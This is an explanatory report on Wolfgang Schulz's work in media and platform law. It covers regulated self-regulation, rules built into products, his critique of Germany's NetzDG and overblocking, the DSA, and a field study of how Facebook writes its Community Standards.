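# Wolfgang Schulz on AI regulation and platform governance

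## Who is Wolfgang Schulz, and how does Schulz think law can steer technology?

Wolfgang Schulz is a German legal scholar who works on media law, the regulation of internet companies and the legal problems of decisions that software makes or prepares. Schulz holds a chair at the University of Hamburg, directs the Leibniz Institute for Media Research, still widely known by its older name Hans-Bredow-Institut (HBI), and is a research director of the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin. Much of Schulz's work is about the practical difficulty a legislature faces in changing the behavior of a fast-moving industry that knows far more about its own services than the legislature does.

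An information intermediary is a service, such as a search engine or a social network, that connects people with content that others have made. A platform is an intermediary on which users publish to one another under the operator's rules; in this report, the word refers mainly to social networks. Private ordering means that a company or an association, instead of the state, makes rules and enforces them. Schulz has written about private ordering through social networks' terms of use and, less obviously, through software that controls what owners can do with a product.

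### Career, and an institute with Google's money

Schulz studied law and journalism in Hamburg, began teaching information and communication law there in 1997 and joined the board of directors of the Hans-Bredow-Institut (HBI) in 2001. Schulz completed the habilitation, the German qualification for a professorship, in 2009. According to the HBI's profile page *Prof. Dr. Wolfgang Schulz*, last updated in September 2026, Schulz has held the Hamburg chair in media law and public law, a joint appointment of the university and the HBI, since November 2011 and has been a director of HIIG since February 2012.

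Much of Schulz's career has been spent advising public bodies. Schulz sat on the Bundestag's inquiry commission on the internet and digital society from 2010 to 2013, and later chaired a Council of Europe committee on internet intermediaries. Schulz also holds a UNESCO Chair on freedom of communication and information. According to HIIG's *Wolfgang Schulz, Prof. Dr*, Schulz prefers functional comparison, which means looking at how different countries handle the same problem, whatever their statutes call it.

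HIIG began as a project of three Berlin institutions, the Humboldt University, the University of the Arts and the WZB Berlin Social Science Center, with the HBI as a partner from Hamburg. Each of the four seconded one researcher. Google (2011) announced the plan that July and listed Schulz as the founding director for media governance, alongside Ingolf Pernice for constitutional law, Jeanette Hofmann for internet governance and Thomas Schildhauer for innovation.

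Google announced the institute because it was paying for it. Associated Press' *Google to open research institute* (2011) reported that Google would provide 4.5 million euros over the first three years, after which the institute would look for other sponsors. The broadcaster DW immediately asked whether a company with a reputation for hoarding data was now extending its influence into independent research. The Local, an English-language news site, reported similar questions from bloggers and the German media, and one institute member's reply that a strict firewall separated Google from the researchers. When the institute opened in October, Google (2011) wrote that it was not a "Google Institute" and promised not to interfere with the research.

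Those assurances came from the donor and the recipient, so the structure behind them matters more than their wording. The directors held posts at established academic institutions, and an outside scientific advisory board was to oversee the research. But the institute still depended on Google money after the first three years. HIIG's *Internet research in Germany supported by 4.5 Million* (2019) announced a further 4.5 million euros from a Google subsidiary and described the gift as final. Other funders and project grants covered about half of that year's budget. HIIG's *Financing* also lists Facebook, whose rule-making Schulz later studied, among the institute's former partners, funders and supporters. Institutional funding now comes from three non-profit foundations, which HIIG (2025) said would together give four million euros. None of this shows that Google or Facebook shaped anything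 Schulz wrote, but it is relevant because he often writes about both companies.

HIIG also co-founded the Global Network of Internet and Society Research Centers, and Schulz sits on the network's executive committee. In 2015, Schulz and Urs Gasser published observations from a series of national case studies on online intermediaries. In 2020, Schulz helped open a project on the ethics of digitalisation that HIIG ran with Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and the Digital Asia Hub.

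### Regulated self-regulation

Schulz's main idea about steering technology, regulated self-regulation, predates both HIIG and Facebook. He and Thorsten Held set it out in *Regulierte Selbstregulierung als Form modernen Regierens* (Schulz and Held, 2002), a report for the federal government's commissioner for culture and media. They defined it as self-regulation that fits into a frame set by the state or rests on a legal basis. Wolfgang Hoffmann-Riem, a judge of the Federal Constitutional Court by the time of the report, had brought the term into German legal debate.

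The concept sits between command regulation, in which the state writes the rules and checks that people obey them, and pure self-regulation, in which the state stays out and trusts firms, associations or the market to produce the result it wants. Schulz and Held thought legislators chose one or the other too readily, and that command regulation was especially difficult in fast-changing fields.

Their central reason is that regulators lack knowledge. To prescribe conduct in detail, a regulator has to understand how a service works, what its operator could do about a harm and what side effects would follow, all before the industry has settled on a course. Firms learn these things first-hand, while the state lacks the privileged control over information that it has over force. Schulz and Held add that companies will resist a law that ignores their interests or move abroad, and that no statute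 can compel initiative or a sense of responsibility.

So the state hands over part of the job of regulating to a private body, which may write the rules itself or only apply rules the state has written. In Australia, the report's main case study, industry associations drafted codes for broadcasting and telecommunications and a public regulator registered them. One Australian expert told the researchers that "nothing has been given away", and the regulator could replace a failed code with a binding standard of its own.

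The state keeps the larger part of the scheme. It sets the goals and decides which private bodies or codes qualify. It can demand new rules when a new kind of programme appears, let its approval expire after a few years, and take the job back if the private body fails. It also holds penalties in reserve. Here Schulz and Held draw on Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, who argue in *Responsive Regulation* (1992) that regulators achieve more with a gentle approach when they have severe and varied penalties available. Variety matters as much as severity, because if the only sanction is to abolish the whole arrangement, nobody expects the regulator to use it and the threat stops working.

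Schulz and Held did not think this approach suited every problem. The state itself must deal with content that the constitution requires it to ban outright, such as broadcasts that violate human dignity. Questions of taste are outside the state's power and are left to voluntary self-regulation alone. The scheme also needs firms whose interests overlap at least partly. Australian self-regulation broke down over interconnection, the terms on which telephone companies carry each other's calls, because the companies wanted opposite things. Schulz and Held warned that a former monopolist could use such talks just to stall. That warning applies fairly readily to markets with one or two dominant platforms.

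### An example: an old film at an earlier hour

The German system for protecting minors in the media shows how these parts work together. A broadcaster might want to show an old film earlier in the evening than its age rating allows, arguing that the rating dates from stricter times. Before the reform, the state media authorities, the public bodies that supervise private broadcasting, decided on such exceptions themselves. They had to consider the industry body's opinion but did not have to follow it.

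In March 2002 the federal and state governments agreed on an outline for a different arrangement. Schulz and Held analysed the governments' outline in their report two months later and suggested refinements.

1. An industry body applies for recognition to the Commission for the Protection of Minors in the Media (KJM), a new central supervisor. It must show that its examiners are independent and competent, that its members fund it properly, and that its rules are fit to protect minors effectively. Recognition lasts for a limited time.
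2. The broadcaster submits the film to this body, and the examiners decide whether the earlier slot is acceptable.
3. The KJM may review the decision, but it respects a margin of assessment. It does not simply ask whether it would have decided differently.
4. If the broadcaster has kept to the body's conditions, that fact limits or rules out sanctions against it, even where the KJM would have preferred another outcome.

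The third step matters most. Schulz and Held compared it to how German courts review examination results. A judge will not re-mark the paper, but will intervene if the examiners broke the procedure or relied on irrelevant considerations. They proposed the same restraint for the KJM, perhaps with an exception for obvious mistakes. If the regulator reopened every decision, a broadcaster would gain nothing by going to the industry body first. However, they wanted a stricter review of the system as a whole. The KJM could examine random samples in full and use the results in deciding on the industry body's recognition, without punishing the broadcaster that had relied on it.

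They also proposed a rule for what German lawyers call black sheep. A broadcaster that repeatedly shows films against the body's decision would lose access to self-regulation and have to ask the KJM for every approval, while other broadcasters could continue as before.

The resulting treaty between the German states, the JMStV, took effect in 2003 and kept the basic design. According to the *Amtliche Begründung zum Jugendmedienschutz-Staatsvertrag*, the official explanatory memorandum, the industry bodies act on their own responsibility but must observe the media authorities' statutes and guidelines, and can lose recognition if protection proves ineffective. Section 19 of the *JMStV* requires them to hear the provider before deciding, give written reasons and run a complaints office. Youth welfare bodies can ask for a review. Schulz has continued to work on the subject, most recently in a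 joint opinion on a further reform with Stephan Dreyer, Jasmin Hamid Habib, Matthias C. Kettemann and Tobias Mast.

### From broadcasting to data protection

Schulz and Held had already named data protection as a promising field in 2002. Their model came from Britain, where the Information Commissioner, the data-protection regulator, had published an audit manual that let companies check themselves against the criteria the regulator would use in an inspection.

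The GDPR, the EU's data-protection regulation, goes further. Articles 40 and 41 let an association draft a code of conduct that specifies what the regulation requires in its trade. A public authority approves the code, and an accredited private body monitors the firms that sign up. The authority can withdraw the accreditation if that body does its job badly. This arrangement resembles the KJM system in the film example. Schulz wrote the commentary on these articles for a 2017 handbook on the GDPR and, in a talk in Hong Kong that September, asked whether co-regulation through codes of conduct could "do the trick".

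A broadcaster that follows a recognised body's decision gains real protection from sanctions, while a company that follows an approved GDPR code gets less. Adherence helps the company demonstrate compliance and counts in its favour when an authority sets a fine, but the authority keeps all its powers. By the logic of the 2002 report, this gives companies less reason to join. Incentives were a problem even in the protection of minors, where companies with extensive online offerings were reluctant to join a recognised body.

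### Who watches the private body?

The obvious worry about all such arrangements is capture, in which a regulator comes to adopt the industry's point of view. Regulated self-regulation seems to encourage this, since officials sit in working groups with the firms they supervise. It also weakens accountability, because voters cannot remove an industry association that protects children badly, as they could a government, and outsiders may never learn what the association negotiated in private.

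Schulz and Held proposed legal safeguards against this danger. The law can give consumer or youth-protection groups a right to take part, require the private body to publish its decisions, put a time limit on that body's recognition, and oblige the regulator to report on results. They acknowledged that these safeguards have drawbacks, since public sessions discourage frank discussion and officials who keep their distance learn less. They left the right distance to be decided field by field.

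The reply is sensible, but the evidence for it is thin. For Australia, they interviewed 18 experts and compared the codes as written with German rules, finding the two about equally strict. They did not fully check whether companies obeyed the codes. The reply also holds only if the regulator has the staff and the will to use its reserve powers, and a captured regulator has lost that will.

### Governance by Things

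The 2002 scheme deals with organisations that make or apply rules. In *‘Governance by Things’ as a challenge to regulation by law*, Schulz and Dankert (2016) turn to rules built into products. They start from the American lawyer Lawrence Lessig's phrase "code is law", by which he meant that software governs behaviour online as effectively as statutes do. Code determines what people can do, whereas law, social norms and contracts set out what they ought to do.

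Their online example is the labour platform Upwork. Germany introduced a national minimum wage in 2015 after a long political struggle. Upwork introduced one worldwide, without any parliamentary debate, by changing its software so that some users could no longer enter an hourly rate below four dollars. Some low-skilled workers dropped out of the market because they could no longer offer their labour at a price anyone would pay.

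Schulz and Kevin Dankert use the term Governance by Things for the use of sensors and motors to apply this kind of rule in the physical world. A statute can order drivers to wear a seat belt, but the police can fine them only after they have disobeyed. A car that will not start until the belt is fastened prevents the violation automatically, turning the duty to buckle up into a physical condition for driving.

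When a judge applies a norm to an unusual case, the judge also reinterprets it, drawing on a sense of fairness that nobody has fully written down. This is how old statutes keep up with new circumstances. Schulz and Dankert argued that algorithms cannot do this because they always work from explicit knowledge. That premise is outdated, since nobody writes out the rules by which a trained model recognises a pedestrian or summarises a contract. The point about legitimacy holds up better. A court gives reasons and a losing party can appeal, but a car owner gets neither reasons nor an appeal when a software update changes the rules the car follows.

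Schulz and Dankert also worried about the maker's position. German courts had allowed the operators of chatrooms and forums to exclude users who broke the terms of use, by analogy with a householder's right to make a guest leave. Schulz and Dankert imagined this reasoning applied to smart homes, where the owner would live under the house rules of whoever designed the home's algorithms. Competition might keep such designers in check, but digital markets tend towards a few large suppliers.

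Technology also fails. Hackers had shown in 2015 that they could take over functions of a car remotely, and an automated credit system had turned down a former head of the US Federal Reserve when he tried to refinance his mortgage. People can challenge a misapplied statute in court before they pay the fine. A self-executing rule takes effect without that check, and a mistake in a car or a door lock can physically harm people. Under German law as it stood, Schulz and Dankert expected liability for accidents to shift from drivers towards manufacturers. They also concluded that ordinary law stays necessary alongside the technology, since some people will always find a way round the sensor.

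Schulz and Dankert proposed second-order regulation, in which the state writes rules for the people who write rules into products. Their example is a drone programmed not to fly near airports. Some manufacturers had already programmed such zones voluntarily. A law could define the zones, require manufacturers to load publicly maintained maps, and even let property owners choose whether delivery drones may cross their land. The drone would still enforce the rule, but a public body would decide what the rule is. Schulz and Dankert wanted to reserve this approach for matters that count as a "public affair", above all where health or life is at stake. They gave no test for what counts beyond the weight of the interests involved, so the legislature would have to make that difficult judgment.

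A child's tablet illustrates the idea. If a parent sets it to age twelve, it will not open a game rated sixteen. This involves no offence or fine, and the hour at which a broadcaster shows something no longer matters. The tablet also has the weaknesses Schulz and Dankert describe. A wrongly rated app can get through, the child can learn the PIN, and the tablet can block a war documentary that a parent in the room would have allowed for homework. The setting also relies on private ordering, because the company that runs the app store may decide how ratings work.

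German law has begun to regulate providers of operating systems. *JMStV 2025* (2025), the current version of the treaty on protecting minors, contains a section of requirements for them and another on apps. This is second-order regulation in Schulz and Dankert's sense, and it raises the same problem as in 2002, because the regulator has to know how operating systems and app stores work internally to write good requirements. Schulz and Held offered a partial answer at the time, suggesting that recognised industry bodies could test whether access controls and filtering software comply with the law. But an industry body may find it much harder to discipline the maker of an operating system its other members depend on than a broadcaster that breaks the rules.

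## What does Schulz think goes wrong when the law makes platforms judge speech?

When the German parliament considered a government bill on social networks in 2017, critics proposed extending the youth-protection model to the networks. Parliament adopted only a small part of this idea. The law it passed, the Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG), gave the networks deadlines for deleting unlawful posts, backed by large fines. Schulz criticised it before it passed and has since used it to show how a law against criminal speech can lead companies to remove lawful speech as well.

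### How the NetzDG worked

The law followed a voluntary arrangement that had disappointed the government. In 2015, as large numbers of refugees arrived and hostile posts multiplied, Facebook, Google and Twitter joined a government task force and promised to review and delete most unlawful posts within 24 hours. Peukert (2022) reports in *Das Netzwerkdurchsetzungsgesetz* that, according to later monitoring, YouTube deleted 90 per cent of such posts, Facebook 39 per cent and Twitter one per cent. The government then hurried a bill through parliament before the autumn 2017 election.

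The NetzDG applied to commercial platforms on which users could share content of any kind. It did not cover news sites, email or specialised marketplaces, and networks with fewer than two million registered users in Germany were exempt from its main duties. The law listed 22 existing speech offences, including incitement to hatred, insult and defamation, and created no new ones.

When a network received a complaint about an obviously unlawful post, it had 24 hours to delete the post or block it in Germany. For other unlawful posts the limit was normally seven days. A network could take longer if the decision depended on facts it still had to establish, such as whether an allegation was true, or if it referred the case to a recognised self-regulatory body. It had to give the complainant and the author reasons for its decision. Networks that received more than 100 complaints a year also had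 to publish a report every six months.

The Federal Office of Justice could fine a network only if its complaints system failed systematically, not for a single wrong decision. Fines went up to five million euros, or 50 million for a company.

The referral option was what remained of regulated self-regulation, and it started late. In the official legal evaluation, *Netzwerkdurchsetzungsgesetz in der Bewährung*, Eifert, von Landenberg-Roberg and colleagues (2020) report that the industry association FSM applied for recognition in December 2018 and received it in January 2020, with two large companies taking part. The companies blamed the delay on unclear rules and an office unwilling to talk, while the office blamed the companies' repeated requests for more time to consult their American headquarters.

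### Why Schulz expected lawful posts to disappear

Schulz commented on the draft in writing and is listed among the experts in the Bundestag's *Protokoll der 153. Sitzung* (2017), the record of the hearing that June. He presented the full argument a year later in *Regulating Intermediaries to Protect Privacy Online* (Schulz, 2018), which he, Matthias C. Kettemann and Amélie P. Heldt reprinted in *Probleme und Potenziale des NetzDG* (2019).

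Schulz understood why legislators turned to platforms. Facebook said it made more than 100,000 content decisions a month in Germany alone, so courts could not decide every case. Platforms can also act before a post spreads, even if nobody knows who wrote it.

Speech offences are hard to judge because they require careful reading. German law protects opinions more strongly than statements of fact, and courts may disagree about which a sentence contains. If several readings are equally plausible, whoever judges the sentence must assume one that makes it protected speech. Schulz doubted that many attacks on a person's reputation would be "obvious" cases.

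Platforms must also handle a large volume of complaints under a deadline and the threat of a fine. A company risks trouble with the authorities if it leaves an unlawful post online, but deleting a lawful post saves it the cost of examining the post. Schulz concluded that a rational company would delete when in doubt. Removing lawful content out of caution in this way is called overblocking.

Schulz argued that if a statute gives a company good reason to remove lawful speech, the state itself interferes with freedom of expression, even though the company does the deleting. The state must then justify the interference as proportionate. Enforcing criminal law is a legitimate aim, but the Bundestag bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Verbesserung der Rechtsdurchsetzung in sozialen Netzwerken* (2017), opened with a complaint about the aggressive and often hateful tone of online debate. Schulz thought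 the state should not regulate the civility of debate unless the debate's freedom and openness were structurally at risk.

The user who wrote the post had a weak position throughout. EDRi's *German social media law sharp criticism from leading legal expert* summarises Schulz's comments on the draft. He objected that the user took no part in the process, even when a court became involved in a fine. The final law allowed a network to ask the user for comment but did not require it to. Schulz also found the fines unpredictable, since the Federal Office of Justice had wide discretion over whether to impose them. That office reports to the justice minister, which is awkward because Germany's constitutional court insists on keeping media regulation at a distance from government.

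Parliament improved the draft. Early versions would have treated mishandling a single post as a violation, but the final law punished only systematic failure. Under the justice ministry's guidelines of March 2018, a company would also not be at fault for misjudging a doubtful case, such as satire or sharp political speech that was borderline criminal. This weakens the incentive argument, probably more than Schulz allowed in 2018, but companies still bear the cost of examining each complaint.

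Schulz's remaining objection was that Germany had no power to pass such a law. Under the EU's E-Commerce Directive of 2000, a company that stores other people's content is liable for it only if it knows of something illegal and fails to act "expeditiously". The directive sets no fixed deadline, and Schulz thought that separate national deadlines would defeat its purpose of harmonising the rules. The directive also leaves supervision to the country where a service is established, which for Facebook and Google was Ireland. Article 3(4) allows other countries to act against a particular service, but Schulz read this as an exception for individual cases that could not justify a general law.

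The EU's Court of Justice adopted that reading of Article 3(4) in November 2023, in a case that Google, Meta and TikTok brought over a similar Austrian law. The judgment did not concern the NetzDG, but the German law's main duties would probably have failed under the same reasoning. The court did not decide whether a fixed deadline is compatible with "expeditiously".

### A selfie with Angela Merkel

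In *Roles and Responsibilities of Information Intermediaries*, a 2019 essay for the Hoover Institution, Schulz developed the point about context using the example of a photograph. A Syrian refugee had taken a selfie with Chancellor Angela Merkel, and right-wing groups circulated it, falsely claiming that the refugee was involved in terrorism. Platforms removed some posts that called the refugee a "terrorist", but they also removed posts that repeated the claim in order to criticise it.

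A filter that looks for a particular picture and word will catch both posts that spread a lie and posts that rebut it. Human moderators can do better, but they usually see only what is on the platform, while a court can hear both sides and demand evidence. Schulz noted that platforms seemed to have more trouble with insult and defamation than with incitement to hatred, and suspected this was because insult and defamation depend more on context.

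Schulz also wrote that automated systems could not reliably detect irony or double meanings. Current language models often can, so this part of the argument is dated. Schulz allowed for such progress in the 2018 paper, writing that whether a measure is proportionate depends on the state of the technology. Better filters should therefore strengthen the legal case for automated removal when the meaning is clear from the post and its context. They strengthen it much less when a post accuses a restaurant owner of poisoning a customer, because the platform still doesn't know whether it happened.

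Schulz proposed reserving very fast removal for grave and imminent harm, such as a false rumour that might send a mob after a minority group. Other cases would go through a slower procedure with human moderators and, where necessary, outside fact-checkers or a hearing of both parties. Schulz acknowledged that such measures had costs but did not estimate them. The costs could be very large, given hundreds of thousands of complaints every six months.

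### Did platforms delete too much?

Schulz admitted in 2019 that the data could not prove overblocking. For the first half of 2018, Twitter reported 264,818 NetzDG complaints and YouTube 214,827, while Facebook reported 886. Facebook had made it harder to complain under the NetzDG than under its own rules, and it did not have to include removals under those rules in its reports.

The justice ministry commissioned Eifert and colleagues to evaluate the law. They sent questionnaires to networks, lawyers, prosecutors, associations and the Federal Office of Justice, and studied court decisions, about 100 press reports and the networks' own reports up to mid-2019. They were not asked to assess whether the law was constitutional or compatible with EU law. They found that complaints rose from about 485,000 in the first half of 2018 to about 806,000 a year later, while the share that led to removal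 fell from roughly 18 to 15 per cent.

They judged the complaints system mostly favourably. They called the fear of systematic overblocking speculative and implausible, because neither the people affected nor an attentive press had reported it. But they had no set of decisions to check, and said that a clear answer would require one. They also observed that a wrongful deletion becomes public only if the post's author makes it public, so the lack of reports is rather weak evidence. The low removal rate also proves little, because users may report a great deal of lawful content and the rate does not show whether the removed posts were unlawful.

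Eifert and colleagues also disputed that the incentive was one-sided. They read the law as allowing fines for networks that systematically deleted too much, as well as for those that deleted too little. Other lawyers disagreed, and the ministry's guidelines covered only failures to delete, so a cautious company would probably still have seen more risk in deleting too little.

Some of their findings support Schulz. One network classed 95 per cent of its unlawful content as "obviously" unlawful and another classed under nine per cent that way, which suggests that it was unclear what counted as obvious. In the first half of 2019, Twitter received almost half a million complaints and asked the people who had posted the content for their side 17 times, while YouTube never asked. Eifert and colleagues suggested considering requiring platforms to hear from the poster whenever a post was not obviously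 unlawful.

Peukert found little enforcement. By the end of June 2020, the Federal Office of Justice had opened 1,462 proceedings, mostly after users complained that a post was still online, but it had issued only one fine. It fined Facebook two million euros for hiding the complaint form and so reporting too few complaints, and the case was still pending in October 2021.

The law's larger effect may have been indirect, through the platforms' own rules. YouTube and Twitter checked complaints against their terms of use first and applied the NetzDG only to posts that those terms allowed. By 2021 hardly any of YouTube's removals depended on the NetzDG. Peukert describes networks avoiding demanding legal duties by deleting posts under their own rules. Networks had expanded their hate-speech rules since 2017, and in June 2020 Facebook deleted a sentence that permitted humour and social commentary.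 Peukert thinks the NetzDG probably contributed to this tightening. The companies also had commercial reasons for it, since advertisers dislike appearing next to abuse.

This makes overblocking harder to define. Peukert would limit the word to the deletion of posts that break neither the law nor valid terms of use. Schulz's constitutional argument also covers lawful posts deleted under stricter terms that the state pushed companies to adopt, because the state still caused their removal. The studies did not measure overblocking under either definition, so they neither showed nor refuted it. Measuring it would require lawyers to assess a random sample of deleted posts, including those deleted under the networks' own rules. Even then, it would be hard to separate the NetzDG's influence from that of advertisers.

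There is better evidence that a post's author lacked protection. Peukert points out that a complainant could get a post removed within 24 hours, while its author had to sue to get it back. In 2021 parliament required networks to review deletions on request, including those made under their own terms and those made by software.

### The Council of Europe's alternative

Schulz had meanwhile helped to write a different set of rules at the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU. In 2016 and 2017 he chaired the committee there that drafted Recommendation CM/Rec(2018)2 and produced a study on algorithms. The member states' Committee of Ministers adopted the recommendation in 2018.

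About half of it addresses states. Any restriction needs a clear legal basis, and an authority should get an order from a court, or from an independent body whose decisions a court can review, before compelling an intermediary to restrict content. Schulz's 2018 paper mentions exceptions for urgent cases and for content that is illegal whatever its context, such as child sexual abuse material. States may hold a company co-responsible for content it stores if it learns that the content is illegal and does not act promptly. But they must not design complaint procedures that encourage the removal of lawful content, "for example due to inappropriately short timeframes". The content's author should hear of a restriction as early as possible, unless that would interfere with a police investigation.

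The other half addresses companies and follows the UN's principles on business and human rights, under which companies have a responsibility to respect human rights even though human-rights treaties do not bind them directly. Under the Recommendation, companies should provide effective complaint procedures and arrange human review where automated moderation may misjudge context.

The Recommendation is not binding, so a user cannot sue a state or a platform for breaking it. But the European Court of Human Rights can draw on such texts when it interprets the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds states.

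The Recommendation also doesn't take the job of judging speech away from platforms. Its requirement of a court order applies when an authority compels removal, but if an ordinary user complains, the company still has to decide. Given Schulz's own point about volume, this is hard to avoid, so the Recommendation mainly makes the company's decision slower, better informed and easier to challenge.

### What the DSA changed

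The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU regulation on the duties of online intermediaries, became fully applicable in February 2024. In May 2024, a German statute repealed most of the NetzDG, leaving mainly the duty to name a recipient in Germany for legal documents.

Because the DSA is EU law, the objection that Germany had acted alone no longer applies. The DSA also replaces the fixed deadlines with a requirement, in Article 16, that platforms process complaints in a timely, diligent and objective manner. A complaint legally counts as giving the platform knowledge of illegal content only if a diligent company could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. This largely addresses Schulz's worry about doubtful cases.

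Authors gain even more. A platform that restricts a post must give the author its reasons, whether it relies on the law or on its own terms. The author then has at least six months to complain to the platform for free, and the platform may not leave the decision to software alone. After that, the author can go to court or to a certified dispute-settlement body, whose decision does not bind the platform.

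Trusted flaggers are organisations with proven expertise in spotting illegal content. A national regulator, the Digital Services Coordinator, grants the status, and platforms must prioritise their reports. A flagger must publish annual reports on its work and can lose its status if it sends too many inaccurate reports.

National coordinators must be politically independent, but the European Commission, a political body, supervises the largest platforms. Fines can reach six per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, and "illegal content" covers far more than the 22 offences in the NetzDG. Platforms still decide first whether a post is lawful.

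### Is the DSA censorship?

In 2025 the US and Europe quarrelled over the DSA. In February, US Vice-President J.D. Vance warned Europe about digital censorship at the Munich Security Conference. In July, the Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee published a report, claiming in its title that the DSA "compels global censorship and infringes on American free speech". In Germany, politicians from the right-wing populist AfD called for the DSA to be abolished. Elon Musk, whose platform X was fined 120 million euros in December for transparency failures, wanted to abolish the EU itself.

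Kettemann and Schulz have defended the DSA in a newspaper article, which HIIG's *This is not censorship!* (2026) announced in March, and at greater length in July in *Between accusations of censorship and platform power* (2026). They point out that censorship in German law means state control before publication, aimed at suppressing unwelcome political speech. The DSA provides for no such control. Trusted flaggers can report posts but cannot delete them, and a fact-check has no specific legal effect. They mainly argue that the DSA limits the power of private companies, which used to remove posts without having to explain why.

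This answers the cruder charge, but the Republican report's use of the word "global" raises a harder one. Eifert and colleagues noted that some networks blocked a post only in Germany if it broke only the NetzDG, but deleted it worldwide if it also broke their own rules. If European pressure leads a company to tighten its worldwide rules, Americans could lose posts that are lawful where they live. Whether the DSA has had this effect is an empirical question that a definition of censorship does not settle.

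The definition is also in tension with Schulz's earlier work. In 2019 Schulz used the phrase "(enforced) private censorship" when discussing laws like the NetzDG, and argued that state pressure on a company can itself violate free expression. Kettemann and Schulz now call overblocking evidence of platforms' power, not of state censorship. Yet they also write that a law creates an incentive for excessive caution if it consistently punishes failures to remove illegal posts more severely than mistaken removals, which is very close to Schulz's objection to the NetzDG. The better defence of the definition is that authors now have ways to challenge removals that did not exist in 2017.

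They also concede that state funding of civil-society groups is sensitive and requires transparency and a clear separation of roles. The DSA also requires very large platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include harm to civic discourse and elections and can therefore involve lawful posts. Kettemann and Schulz fear that this turns social conflicts into compliance exercises, in which companies, auditors and regulators increasingly decide which risks from speech are acceptable. They want the coordinators to make clear that careless overblocking can itself be a systemic risk. To enforce that, a regulator would have to examine samples of deleted posts, which Eifert and colleagues did not have.

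## Who should control the rules and rankings of large platforms?

The networks make most removals under their own terms, so the people who write those terms probably affect everyday speech more than the NetzDG did. Outsiders knew little about how these people worked until 2019, when Facebook let a researcher from Hamburg observe the team that wrote its Community Standards, the rules on what users may post. Kettemann and Schulz (2020) reported the findings of this pilot study in *Setting Rules for 2.7 Billion*.

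### A week inside Facebook

Kettemann and Schulz wrote the paper together, and Kettemann did the fieldwork. Kettemann spent a week in late August 2019 with Facebook's Product Policy team in California, joined further meetings online in October and November, and held final interviews in December. The team knew about the research, and Kettemann observed without taking part. The fieldwork produced 751 numbered notes, and the project followed fifteen rule changes under way at the same time. Kettemann and Schulz compared the notes with Facebook's own documents and with human-rights law. They had written a research guide beforehand, partly to guard against an internet lawyer's tendency to see legal norms everywhere.

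Facebook could check the Hans-Bredow-Institut's *Setting Communication Rules for 2.7 Billion People* (2020) for confidential information before publication, and it asked for no cuts. According to the paper, the institute paid for the study and neither sought nor received money from Facebook. But its agreement with Facebook prevents it from sharing the notes with other researchers, so nobody outside can check how Kettemann interpreted the meetings.

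In 2009 Facebook's moderators worked from about a page of things to delete, which one early employee remembered as "things like Hitler and naked people". Ten years later, a change to the rules went through a long procedure.

1. The team collected signs that a rule needed changing, from moderators, research, users or the press, and chose which to pursue.
2. A coordinator introduced the possible change at the Product Policy Forum, a meeting of about 30 employees at headquarters and 75 in other offices.
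3. A working group planned the research and the consultation. In-house researchers reviewed the academic literature, while a Stakeholder Engagement team spoke to NGOs, activists and academics, mostly in private.
4. The working group discussed the feedback, consulted other departments and asked senior management for its view.
5. After a rehearsal, the coordinator took the options back to the Forum, which adopted a new rule or left the old one alone.
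6. Staff settled the wording and trained the moderators before the rule took effect. Facebook published the Forum's minutes and slides.

Schulz compared the way this procedure balanced interests to a legislative process. People may accept a rule they dislike if they think it was made fairly, and Facebook's principles for consultation relied on this idea.

Law hardly came up. Staff wanted a rule that was "thoughtful", consistent with existing policies and simple enough for moderators to apply. In its stated values, Facebook ranked "voice", its word for free expression, above authenticity, safety, privacy and dignity. Kettemann never heard anyone cite a specific human-rights norm in a working group or a call with outsiders, although some staff had worked with such norms. American ideas about free speech and civil rights were the main link to any existing legal order. One employee told Kettemann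 and Schulz, "We are making rules up." They concluded that Facebook was building its own private legal order, largely without reference to state law or international human rights.

Unlike a parliament, Facebook chose who would speak for its 2.7 billion users. It preferred well-known organisations, went back to those that had been useful before and asked them whom else to consult. It usually kept their names confidential. Kettemann and Schulz saw a risk that this approach would favour individual liberties over social rights. Staff tried to correct for a Western bias, and one asked in a meeting whether Africa was "okay with this". But in at least one case the proposed rule was so detailed that some of the NGOs consulted seemed unable to follow it.

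### What the pilot could not show

Kettemann and Schulz called their results a snapshot that does not generalise, even to other decisions at Facebook. They never heard a commercial argument for or against a rule, which is surprising in a company that earns its money from advertising. They accepted that staff might have already absorbed such considerations or discussed them in other meetings. Staff may also have talked differently in front of a visitor.

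The largest gap in Kettemann and Schulz's findings was the role of Facebook's top management. Some rule changes came from Mark Zuckerberg or Sheryl Sandberg, then the chief operating officer, and management gave feedback on others. Kettemann and Schulz could not establish when it did so or how much its feedback counted.

Later events made this gap more important. At first Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, moved closer to human-rights law. It published a human-rights policy, and its new Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts, began to review moderation decisions against international standards. But in January 2025 Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosen its rules on topics such as immigration and gender. In April the Board complained that Meta had acted hastily and departed from its regular procedure. A careful procedure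 does little to make a company's rules legitimate if the chief executive can skip it for the most important decisions.

### Public standards for private rules

Schulz and Christian Ollig discussed one response, "hybrid speech governance", in 2023. Companies would keep writing their own rules, but public standards would bind them.

German courts had already begun to do this. Kettemann and Schulz report that American courts had rejected every attempt by users to force a platform to carry their posts, while a growing number of German courts interpreted Facebook's rules in light of the constitutional right to free expression. In July 2021 the Federal Court of Justice took a middle position, ruling that Facebook may prohibit lawful speech but needs an objective reason, must tell users about a removal, and must hear them before it suspends an account.

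Article 14(4) of the DSA gives this approach a basis in EU law by requiring platforms to apply and enforce their terms diligently, objectively and proportionately, with due regard to users' fundamental rights. If a platform that bans a racist slur removes a post in which a victim quotes it, the victim can argue that the platform applied its rule disproportionately, even if the rule has no exception for quotation. According to the Hans-Bredow-Institut's *When in Doubt, For Freedom of Expression* (2026), Ollig, writing alone, calls the provision a "core element" of the DSA with "revolutionary content".

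That may be too hopeful, because Article 14(4) covers applying and enforcing terms but doesn't mention writing them. A platform could adopt a harsh rule and comply by enforcing it evenly if courts read the article narrowly. Under a broad reading, courts could strike down the rule itself, but they would have to weigh users' rights against the company's freedom to conduct its business, with little guidance from the text. Landesanstalt für Medien NRW (2025), the media regulator for North Rhine-Westphalia, described the debate over how far fundamental rights bind platforms as continuing and intense.

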